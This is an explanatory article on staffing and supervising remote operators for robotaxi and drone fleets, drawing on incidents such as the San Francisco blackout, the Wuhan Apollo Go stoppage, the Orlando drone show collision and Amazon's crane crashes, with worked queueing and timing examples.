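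The queue also outlasts the surge. If demand then falls to 80% of capacity, the agents reduce the backlog by 1,680 requests an hour and need more than two hours to clear it. If the company had ended the surge after ten minutes, 600 cars would have been in the queue, and the last would have waited about four minutes.

Real queues can grow faster than this, because a car that stops in a junction blocks others, which may then request help too. But a stopped car usually has only one open request, which generally limits the queue to the number of cars affected.

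### Staffing for requests that arrive in batches

Daw, Hampshire and Jamol Pender developed their staffing method with *look-ahead assistance* in mind. This proposed service would help a car that is approaching an uncertain scene. Software would simulate many ways the scene could develop, and remote staff would choose what the car should do in each, so one request would create a batch of tasks. According to the paper, batches can also come from bursts of requests and from groups of cars travelling close together.

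A company that receives requests for help in batches has to decide what counts as enough staff. It can aim to start work immediately on at least one request in each batch, or on all of them. For a batch of 50, the first target requires one free operator and the second requires 50. The two targets are the same when requests arrive one at a time.

Daw and Hampshire prove that when batches and staff are both large, the queue behaves like water behind a dam. Each batch of tasks raises the level suddenly, and the water then drains. If task times follow an exponential distribution, it drains at a constant rate while all operators are busy, and increasingly slowly once some are idle. A company can simulate this water level instead of every task, which takes much less computing.

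Batches weaken the main advantage of a large pool of operators, which is that random peaks and lulls largely cancel out. Suppose requests arrive at random times in batches of *b* and keep an average of *L* operators busy. With exponential handling times and no shortage of staff, the number of busy operators has a standard deviation of √(*L*(*b* + 1)/2). For a load of 56 and single requests, the standard deviation is 7.5, so 70 operators leave a margin of almost 1.9 standard deviations. If the same work arrives 20 requests at a time, the standard deviation rises to 24, and the company needs about 101 operators for the same margin.

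The paper still finds that remote centres need far fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in every car. Its staffing method assumes that average demand stays below capacity, so it is useful for smaller surges, such as a closed junction that traps 20 cars. In a long blackout, demand can exceed capacity for hours, and the backlog grows throughout that time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that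 day, but the spike in requests created a backlog.

The timeline combines Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
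| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo to make way for other crews |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
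| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the withdrawal of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

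Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo initially refused to give the regulator this count. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. SFCTA confuses stops with cars when it writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since many cars must have stopped more than once.

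The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these numbers too low because its staff prioritized keeping services running over writing reports. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents.

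The hotline failed along with the queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo had received a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent five calls and 38 minutes trying to get an effective response and failed. The company addressed that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

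In December, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the company's cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that he later said Waymo had responded well once the city told it about the problems, but that "we need them to be more proactive". Waymo says it paused service in response to officials' appeals for people to stay off the streets.

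Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said the company had not immediately cancelled trips because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo's representatives agreed that this was not the first responders' job.

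### Too few agents, or poor management?

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The published numbers partly support him. If each of 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second confirmation, the work would have taken 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for 70 agents. Even if all 829 cars had sent a request at once, 70 agents could have answered them in six minutes.

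A shortage of agents could still explain the backlog if answers took much longer than 30 seconds, if cars asked several times at the same junction, or if most of the agents were busy with other cities. Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how long they took. At the hearing, it also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or what its ratio of remote operators to vehicles was.

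Poor sorting of requests may have made matters worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a bad system for queueing and reassigning requests can cause spiralling delays beyond those caused by a lack of staff. He also noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five Waymos stand in a line, answering the fifth car first doesn't help, because the cars ahead are blocking it. By the time the road clears, the scene has changed and the car may have to request help again.

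Smith, a legal scholar, also questions whether a car that waits for help in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, should count as Level 4. In his view, Level 3 is arguably more accurate because the car depends on a person to get it out of a dangerous position. Cummings concluded from the blackout that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

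### The Wuhan failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In an official statement, they attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said that passengers had got out uninjured.

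Other details are less certain. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars to a traffic officer in a news video. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, but nobody has published how many were on the road that evening. Videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

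Passenger Lu Guanggu was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

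Other passengers had different experiences with the same help line. One said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another got an answer within about 15 seconds of pressing the emergency button, was told there was a network fault, and left the car, according to FintecDaily金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The help line worked for some people while the cars were stopped, so overload may have contributed to its failure. Redialing would add to the load, since 100 stranded passengers who each dial 20 times make 2,000 calls.

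Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the fault was more likely in the communication between the cars and Baidu's central system than in the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states this as fact and says the lost connection made the cars perform a minimal-risk stop where they were, but it names no source. The explanation fits the network messages that passengers received, but nobody in authority has publicly confirmed it. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. As of July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still had not done so in early September.

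If Zhu is right, more remote operators would not have helped in Wuhan, because they could not have reached the cars. The cars would have had to get out of the traffic lanes on their own, as Zhu says they ideally should. In San Francisco, agents could still send answers, but too slowly.

### How China responded

In April, China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in the Straits Times article *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to other cities. Three national agencies called on local governments to conduct full safety reviews, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended during the investigation.

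The reviews ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually in some cities. By early August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three outer districts of Wuhan, although users in one district reported long waits with no car accepting their order.

A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, addresses the suspected cause. According to the July commentary, it requires an automated driving system to respond reasonably using its own onboard equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement is sound whatever happened in Wuhan, because any network can fail.

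The United States had no comparable licensing freeze after San Francisco. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts China's action with the lack of a US federal law on autonomous vehicle safety. A nationwide freeze also affects companies whose cars worked normally that evening, but it gives them a reason to check whether their own cars would have stopped too.

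### Sending fewer requests

The simplest remedy is to stop cars from requesting help with situations they can handle themselves. In the backlog example, the agents could keep up if the cars made 30% fewer requests. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that in an area the company has marked as blacked out, its cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

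Letting cars proceed without asking removes a check that occasionally matters. If agents had answered "no" to one request in 500, letting cars make 7,000 crossings without asking would have sent about 14 of them through when they should have waited. Few of those crossings would have ended in a collision, because the cars would still avoid obstacles. Before dropping a question, a company should look at how often agents answered "no" and what they had noticed.

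Sending one command to the whole fleet concentrates the risk. Suppose agents are wrong 2% of the time. If they answer 1,000 cars separately, about 20 get a wrong answer. If one agent's decision applies to all 1,000, the expected number is still 20, but there is a 2% chance that every car gets a wrong answer. Many cars may then do the same dangerous thing before anyone sees the result of the first mistake.

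A decision that applies to 1,000 cars justifies far more care than a request from one car. Several experts can spend five minutes on it, which they could not do for each car separately. They can send the command to a few cars first and watch what happens. The command should also cover a defined area and expire after a set time, so that cars do not keep treating traffic lights as dark once the lights work again. Each car should still be able to stop if its own sensors contradict the command. An intruder who gained access to such a tool could disrupt a city, so the company should require two people to approve its use.

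### Answering in a better order

Waymo has introduced what SFCTA calls a triage-type system, but has given few details. In a blackout, a useful priority rule would rank cars by what they are blocking. A car blocking an ambulance should come first, followed by one at the head of a line of stopped vehicles. However, a stopped car may not detect that it is causing the jam. City dispatchers who call can therefore give the company valuable information, which it loses if it leaves them on hold.

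Cooper said that Waymo now ensures an open line of communication with the city during large events. This helps a dispatcher get through sooner, but a stuck car will stay where it is unless whoever answers has the authority to put it at the front of the queue or send a crew to it.

### Keeping people in reserve

Handling 12,000 half-minute requests an hour takes 100 agents. If a company has 70 on duty and calls in another 30, who start work half an hour later, 1,800 cars will be waiting by then. The larger team can keep the queue from growing but can't shorten it, so until demand falls, each new request waits nine minutes. A reserve therefore has to be larger than the expected shortfall or start work very quickly.

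Agents in quiet cities can provide part of this reserve at little cost when the emergency is local, but not when a cloud failure affects every city. Managers and trainers can also answer requests if they practise regularly. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the San Francisco hearing, urged Waymo to expand its staff and prepare to bring in many more people in an emergency. The company did not say when it would increase its capacity. It writes in its filing that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists, but experience in managing emergencies does not by itself qualify someone to answer requests from cars.

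### Fewer cars, withdrawn earlier

Some cars will need a roadside crew no matter how many agents are available. If a company has 20 crews and each needs half an hour per car, they can recover 40 cars an hour, so 63 retrievals would take more than an hour and a half. To finish within an hour, with the same share of cars needing retrieval as in San Francisco, the company could have only about 530 cars in the area instead of 829.

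A limit of this kind would mean fewer rides and longer waits on ordinary days. It is also imprecise, because doubling the fleet may more than double the number of blocked streets. SFMTA asks for a less restrictive requirement, that emergency plans grow with the fleet and the service area. Companies would have to discuss these plans with local agencies and test them in exercises. A company with a small fleet could have a simpler plan, but would have to improve it before expanding.

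Withdrawing cars early limits the number exposed only when withdrawal is necessary. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, but incident reports peaked after that because its cars were still on the streets, and those returning to a depot might have to cross more dark junctions. Parking the cars first and bringing them back in waves, as Waymo did, avoids sending hundreds into the same traffic at once.

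If a company withdraws its cars because of a false alarm, it can leave people without a ride during a storm or an evacuation. It can reduce this risk by withdrawing in stages. It can refuse new rides as soon as requests rise sharply, let cars with passengers finish their trips where the roads allow it, and park the empty ones. Waymo's surge alerts could trigger the first stage. A network failure needs a different trigger, because a central order may never reach the cars. Each car has to store its own instructions, including where it may park and how long to try reconnecting before it parks.

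## Overseeing drone fleets

A car in trouble can usually stop and wait, but a drone uses energy just to stay in the air. If its battery runs out or a motor fails, it comes down wherever it is. The people under its route usually have not agreed to that risk and may not know the drone is there.

An operator may have only seconds to act. UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026) summarises investigators' findings about a crash on 1 June 2026, when British police were using a DJI Matrice 300, which weighs more than 7 kg, to search for suspects in West Bridgford. About four minutes into the flight, with the drone 380 feet up and 355 metres away, the controller displayed a warning to land and check the motor arms. Nine seconds later, while the pilot was bringing the drone back, one arm folded and it fell onto a residential street, hitting nobody. Even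 landing straight down would have taken too long, since a descent from that height takes about 23 seconds at 5 metres per second. Someone could have prevented the crash by checking before takeoff that the arms were locked, but the police checklist did not include that check.

### When the link drops

A drone that has lost its link can follow only instructions it already has, so the company has to decide before takeoff what the drone will do. The table shows a typical sequence, though many drones skip some of the steps.

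| Step | What the drone does | What people can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Continues on its route for a few seconds | Try another antenna or network |
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it can't hover | Keep the company's other drones away from it |
| Reroute | Climbs or moves to a place with better reception | Warn air traffic control if it may leave its planned area |
| Return | Flies a stored route back to base | Clear the landing area and delay other flights |
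| Land elsewhere | Flies to a stored emergency site | Send someone to keep bystanders away |
| End the flight | Cuts its motors or opens a parachute | Call for help and secure the wreck |

The battery limits how long a drone can hold. Suppose a drone loses its link 4 km from base with enough energy for six more minutes of flight. At 20 metres per second it needs 200 seconds to get home, which leaves 160 seconds for holding. Against a headwind of 8 metres per second the return takes 333 seconds, which leaves 27. A drone with a fixed holding time that works in calm air could therefore run out of energy before it reaches base in a headwind.

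Drones in a fleet can run out of energy while waiting to land at the same site. If a network failure sends 20 drones home together, each with six minutes of energy left, and the base can land one every 30 seconds, only 12 will land in time. The other eight need somewhere else to land. Like robotaxis, the drones need stored instructions for a network failure, which should give each drone a separate destination or landing time.

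Deliberately ending a flight can be the safest choice when the alternative is a crash among people. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how the handover of a US military MQ-9 went wrong because the receiving ground crew had not calibrated its equipment for the aircraft. The original crew regained control but could not land the damaged aircraft, so the instructor pilot crashed it in a remote area. A delivery drone over a suburb is unlikely to have one within reach.

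A drone's software can also end a flight by mistake. Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024 because rain made their lidar sensors falsely detect the ground and the software shut down the propellers at more than 200 feet, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). A fall from that height takes about three and a half seconds, too little time for a supervisor to diagnose the problem and restart the motors. Before shutting down the propellers, the software should at least check an independent measurement, such as air pressure, to confirm that the drone has landed.

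Drone pilots don't always know how to stop the motors when they need to. In the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2018 crash in Blacksburg, Virginia, a pilot wrongly believed that pulling both control sticks down and inwards would land the drone or shut it down in flight. The drone responded to the sticks as designed, and the crash caused one minor injury. RecallCheck's *Apellix B1 Washing Drone* reproduces the record of a crash in which a building-washing drone flew erratically near air-conditioning equipment. The pilot did not enter the disarm command, which the manual did not explain in detail, and someone was seriously hurt. Making a command to stop the motors easier to use also makes it easier to trigger by accident over a crowd. A two-step command that pilots practise regularly is a reasonable compromise.

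### Avoiding crewed aircraft

*Detect-and-avoid* means finding other aircraft and staying clear of them without a pilot on board to look for them. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position over a radio system called ADS-B Out, which makes them fairly easy for a drone to detect. To find the others, a drone needs cameras, radar or microphones that pick up engine noise, like those on Zipline's delivery aircraft.

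A common industry standard for small drones is to stay at least 2,000 feet to the side of a crewed aircraft or 250 feet above or below it. In the earlier example of a drone and a light aircraft closing head-on at 70 metres per second, detection at 1.5 km leaves about 13 seconds before they are within 2,000 feet of each other. A supervisor who has to find the right drone on a map and understand the traffic around it could easily use all of that time. Descending 250 feet at 5 metres per second takes 15 seconds, so even software that reacts instantly needs to detect the aircraft from farther away, unless the drone and the aircraft already differ somewhat in height.

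The supervisor is more useful before a helicopter reaches the drones than during the encounter. If a hospital calls to say an air ambulance is coming, the supervisor can close the area and hold launches several minutes before any sensor detects the helicopter. If drones do have to dive away, someone should check where they went afterwards, since several may end up close to each other or low on battery.

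Without such equipment, a drone pilot has to see other aircraft to avoid them. In 2017, a hobbyist's drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter, which made an emergency landing. Nobody was hurt. AOPA's *Drone far beyond sight during Black Hawk collision* reports that the NTSB blamed the drone pilot, who failed to see and avoid the helicopter because he had deliberately flown the drone out of sight.

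The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule for routine beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flights, *Part 108*, that would change the default so that drones have the right of way over crewed aircraft. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position with approved equipment or is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to yield in the airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas.

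This rule would give pilots a reason to carry a transmitter, which would help drones avoid them. But a pilot without one would have to spot the drone. The FAA's guidance on collision avoidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see an object, recognise the danger and move the aircraft. At a closing speed of 70 metres per second, the pilot would have to notice a drone a metre or two wide from almost 900 metres away, which few would be likely to do. More than half of the comments from the original comment period were about right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

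### Jamming and false positions

Most drones depend on satellite navigation to determine their position. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, while *spoofing* replaces them with false ones that make the drone calculate the wrong position.

A jammed drone usually detects that it has lost its position. It can hold its place with a downward camera if there is enough light and ground texture, or estimate its movement from motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. If neither method works, a hovering drone drifts with the wind, covering almost 500 metres a minute in a wind of 8 metres per second. A command to return home is then useless because the drone cannot determine the direction of home. A person may still be able to steer it by video to a field or a flat roof if the jammer has not also blocked the command link. If 20 drones are jammed in this way, a supervisor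 can steer only one of them to safety.

Supervisors can identify the cause of signal loss more easily than individual drones can because they see the whole fleet. A single drone that loses its satellite signals may simply have a faulty receiver, but if six in one district lose them within seconds, jamming is much more likely. The supervisor can then stop launches and route other drones around the district. In October 2018, 46 drones in a Hong Kong light show fell into Victoria Harbour, a relatively safe place for them to come down. The city's tourism board blamed jamming.

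Spoofing is harder to notice because the false position also appears on the supervisor's map. If a drone calculates that it is 200 metres east of its true position, it flies 200 metres west to correct the error and appears on course. The Patriot crews had a similar problem, because their icons came from the same system they were supposed to check. A supervisor needs an independent source to check the map against, such as live video or a position from the mobile network. Nobody can compare video and map continuously for a whole fleet, so software has to do it and alert a person when they don't match.

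### Supervising delivery fleets

Zipline, Wing and Amazon all use software to fly their drones along planned routes. A supervisor typically sees a map showing each aircraft's route, battery level and warnings, along with the weather and nearby air traffic. The supervisor's commands are mostly simple, such as delaying a launch, holding, returning or landing. Different aircraft carry them out differently. Zipline's original delivery plane cannot hover, so it holds by circling and comes down under a parachute in an emergency. Wing's aircraft can hover, which makes it easier to hold between buildings, but hovering uses more power than cruising on its wings.

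Watching each aircraft in turn quickly becomes ineffective. A supervisor who looks at each of 20 drones for five seconds returns to the same one every 100 seconds, and in that time a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 2.5 km. Fan-out estimates for drones therefore depend on how well the software alerts the supervisor to the drone that needs attention, and on how many drones might need attention at once.

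US rules set no single limit on how many drones one person may fly. Part 107, the ordinary rule for small commercial drones, limits each pilot to one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Light shows operate under such waivers, and one company's show in Orlando had a single pilot in command of 500 drones. Delivery companies have flown under the Part 135 rules for air carriers, with exemptions that the FAA negotiates with each company.

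Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace much of this with general rules. An *operations supervisor* would have overall responsibility, and *flight coordinators* would oversee the flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence, because the FAA assumes that the aircraft fly themselves and that people give them only simple commands. A delivery company with an ordinary permit could have up to 100 drones in the air, and a larger fleet would need a certificate with stricter oversight. The limit applies to the company, and the proposal sets no standard number of drones per coordinator.

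That flexibility makes sense because the right number depends on the aircraft and the area. It also means a company would have to show that its coordinators can handle a surge, such as 30 drones needing alternate landing sites at once.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that it had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. A Government Accountability Office report had found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He said the department had delayed the rule partly to avoid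 tying it to particular technologies.

European authorities base their requirements on the risk of the particular flight. Under the *specific operations risk assessment* (SORA), an operator estimates the danger on the ground from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below, and the danger in the air from the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. Together these estimates determine an assurance level from I to VI. The required safety measures, which include protection against human error and an evaluation of the operator's interface, become stricter with each level. SORA does not set a fixed number of drones per person either, so the applicant must persuade the authority that its staffing is adequate.

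Each level allows the operator to lose control of a drone roughly a tenth as often as the level below it. At level IV, the target is about once in 10,000 flight hours. At that rate, one person who always has 20 drones in the air would lose control of one about every 500 hours, or every 60 to 65 eight-hour shifts. These figures assume that drones fail independently, which is no longer true if someone sends a wrong file to the whole fleet.

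### One person and a hundred vehicles

Early experiments used far fewer drones. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system faults. Spoken alerts helped them detect faults and navigate, while an autopilot also improved their search for targets. Both reduced the competition between tasks, but neither would have made it practical to fly 100 drones individually.

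The US defence research agency DARPA tested much larger groups of air and ground robots in its OFFSET programme, at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commander of one team's swarm during the final field exercise. An algorithm used data from sensors worn by the commander to estimate overall workload from five components, including cognitive and visual load. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

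The commander chose from a set of *plays*, such as surrounding a building, and adjusted the details without steering any vehicle. Software decided which vehicles went where. If each order took five seconds, ordering 100 drones individually would take more than eight minutes. Choosing a play takes about the same time for ten vehicles as for 100, as long as nothing goes wrong.

Adams and colleagues show that one person can direct a swarm of that size in the field, which earlier simulations could not show. Their result is less useful for deciding how many delivery drones one person can keep safe. The main measure of success was whether the swarm completed its mission, which it can do even after losing several vehicles, but a delivery company can't treat a drone that falls into a playground as an acceptable loss. The commander was also a trained specialist working on a closed military site, where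 other people prepared the vehicles. The exercise cannot show how someone would perform in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift.

A mistake in a play affects every vehicle in it, so the interface should show the predicted paths of the whole group before the operator confirms. Operators can also intervene too soon. Walker and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, describe cases in which a swarm performs better if the operator waits before giving the next command, because the robots need time to settle after the previous one. An operator who sees a group of drones in disorder has to judge whether it is failing or still rearranging itself, and may have only seconds to do so.

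### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones from the company Sky Elements collided above Lake Eola in Orlando, and one flew into a 7-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB published its final report in September 2026.

The show's software required the drones' positions on the ground. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the pilot had entered a centre point about 5 metres from the correct one and a heading about 7 degrees off. The misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The wrong centre also made the software assign drones to the wrong flight paths, so several crossed during takeoff. The NTSB gives the pilot's failure to place the centre over the launch site as the probable cause.

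A virtual boundary, or *geofence*, was supposed to keep drones away from the audience. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced one of the geofence's settings from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The setting was presumably how far a drone could stray before the geofence reacted, since a larger value meant less protection.

The table sets out when someone could have noticed a problem.

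| Moment | Available sign | Useful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setup | Wrong centre, heading and fence setting | A second person checks all three independently |
| Minutes before launch | About five drones do not accept their launch data | Delay the show and repeat the whole checklist |
| Just before launch | After a reboot, all drones but two show green | Remove the two and check what "green" covers |
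| Liftoff | The layers of drones rise unevenly | Stop the show, if the system can do so safely |
| Seconds later | Drones collide and one heads for the audience | None quick enough for that drone |

The green indicators were probably the most misleading sign, because they showed the pilot that the drones were ready to fly but not whether they had the right paths. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths to the drones. A display that compared each drone's stored path with the intended show would have exposed that problem. It would not have exposed a wrong centre shared by both, which someone could find only by measuring the position on the ground.

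The boy's drone was in the air for less than a minute. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that it climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly, and then descended at up to 66 mph before it crossed the geofence. At that speed it covered 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds. Even if the pilot had cut its motors at the fence, it would have kept moving. A drone 20 metres up and travelling sideways at 20 metres per second lands about 40 metres farther on if its motors stop, ignoring air resistance. The crowd's protection therefore depended on its distance from the fence, because no pilot could have stopped the drone in time once it had crossed.

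After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing it and recovering hundreds of drones from the air could create new dangers. He may have been right, since the paths home also depended on the show's data and the drones still flying had moved somewhat apart. They finished the show and landed without further incident. But one good outcome does not show that continuing was safer, and if a pilot has good reason not to use the pause command, the system needs a better command. It could, for example, freeze the drones, check their actual positions, and then lower them in layers.

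It is harder to assess whether the pilot could have stopped the show at liftoff. The uneven layers were visible before the collisions, but he had only a few seconds to recognise that they came from a fault in the data rather than a harmless delay. He had flown about 300 shows, most of which presumably started normally, and a crowd was waiting. He later told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference. Sky Elements agrees with the NTSB's findings and now has two certified pilots at every show, larger safety zones and independent verification of the settings, which lets people catch errors when they have minutes to act.

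### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Each drone weighed more than 80 pounds, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, reproduces the NTSB's factual record of the collision involving the drone that left first. The timeline combines that record with the other drone's.

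| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5:30 a.m. | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| About 6:58 a.m. | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 a.m. | Workers put up the crane |
| 9:47:24 a.m. | The first drone departs |
| 9:49:03 a.m. | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 a.m. | The second drone departs |
| 9:58:04 a.m. | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
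| 9:58:08 a.m. | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning scan was accurate at the time, but the crane went up within about an hour, and the next scan wasn't due until after both crashes. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet, which left almost no margin below the planned route at about 200 feet. The operator also estimated that the drones hit the crane lower, at 150 to 165 feet.

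The crane had been standing for nearly two hours before the first collision, so a person could have prevented it. The building company knew when the crane would go up, and a phone call or a shared notice would have been enough. Another scan at 8:30 would also have found it. More frequent scans cost money and still leave gaps, and notices work only if the people who put up cranes know whom to tell. A drone that reliably detects cranes would need neither scans nor notices, but two MK30s in succession failed to avoid this one.

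Preventing the second collision required much less. Amazon had 7 minutes and 22 seconds between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. By then no one needed to know about the crane, only that a drone had vanished on a route another was about to fly. The crane operator had felt the impact and was examining the damage, but no one who could stop the next launch learned of it in time. NTSB Reports' copy of the second drone's record does not cover what Amazon's supervisors saw in those minutes or whether they tried to hold the drone.

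A simple rule would have covered the gap. When a drone stops sending data and does not appear at its expected landing point, the software closes its route to all other drones until a person has found the cause. Drones sometimes lose contact harmlessly, so the rule would delay some deliveries unnecessarily. If a check takes 15 minutes, that delay is worth accepting to avoid sending another 80-pound aircraft along the same route as a missing one. The supervisor would then decide when to reopen the route, which is a better use of their judgement than searching a screen full of icons for the one drone that has lost contact.

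Amazon paused its drone deliveries near Phoenix. It planned to resume them two days after the crash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

### Calling off a strike

A person supervising an armed drone may have to approve each strike, or the drone may attack by itself unless the person aborts. The difference matters most when the communication link fails. Neither an approval nor an abort can then reach the drone, so it will attack only if it doesn't need approval.

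This problem arises in practice because armies concentrate jammers around the things they want to protect. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second towards a target with a jammer that blocks the drone's link to its operator within 500 metres. The operator loses the ability to abort about 17 seconds before impact. Even if they approved the strike on good evidence, they can't call it off if an ambulance pulls up ten seconds after the link is lost.

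Designers have to choose what a drone does when it loses its link to the operator. If it breaks off the attack, the human decision remains meaningful, but the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer. If it continues, it is more useful to the side that launched it, but the operator cannot abort the attack in the places where fighting is heaviest. Some drones avoid this choice by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that they unwind behind them. Both Russia and Ukraine use these drones widely, although the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

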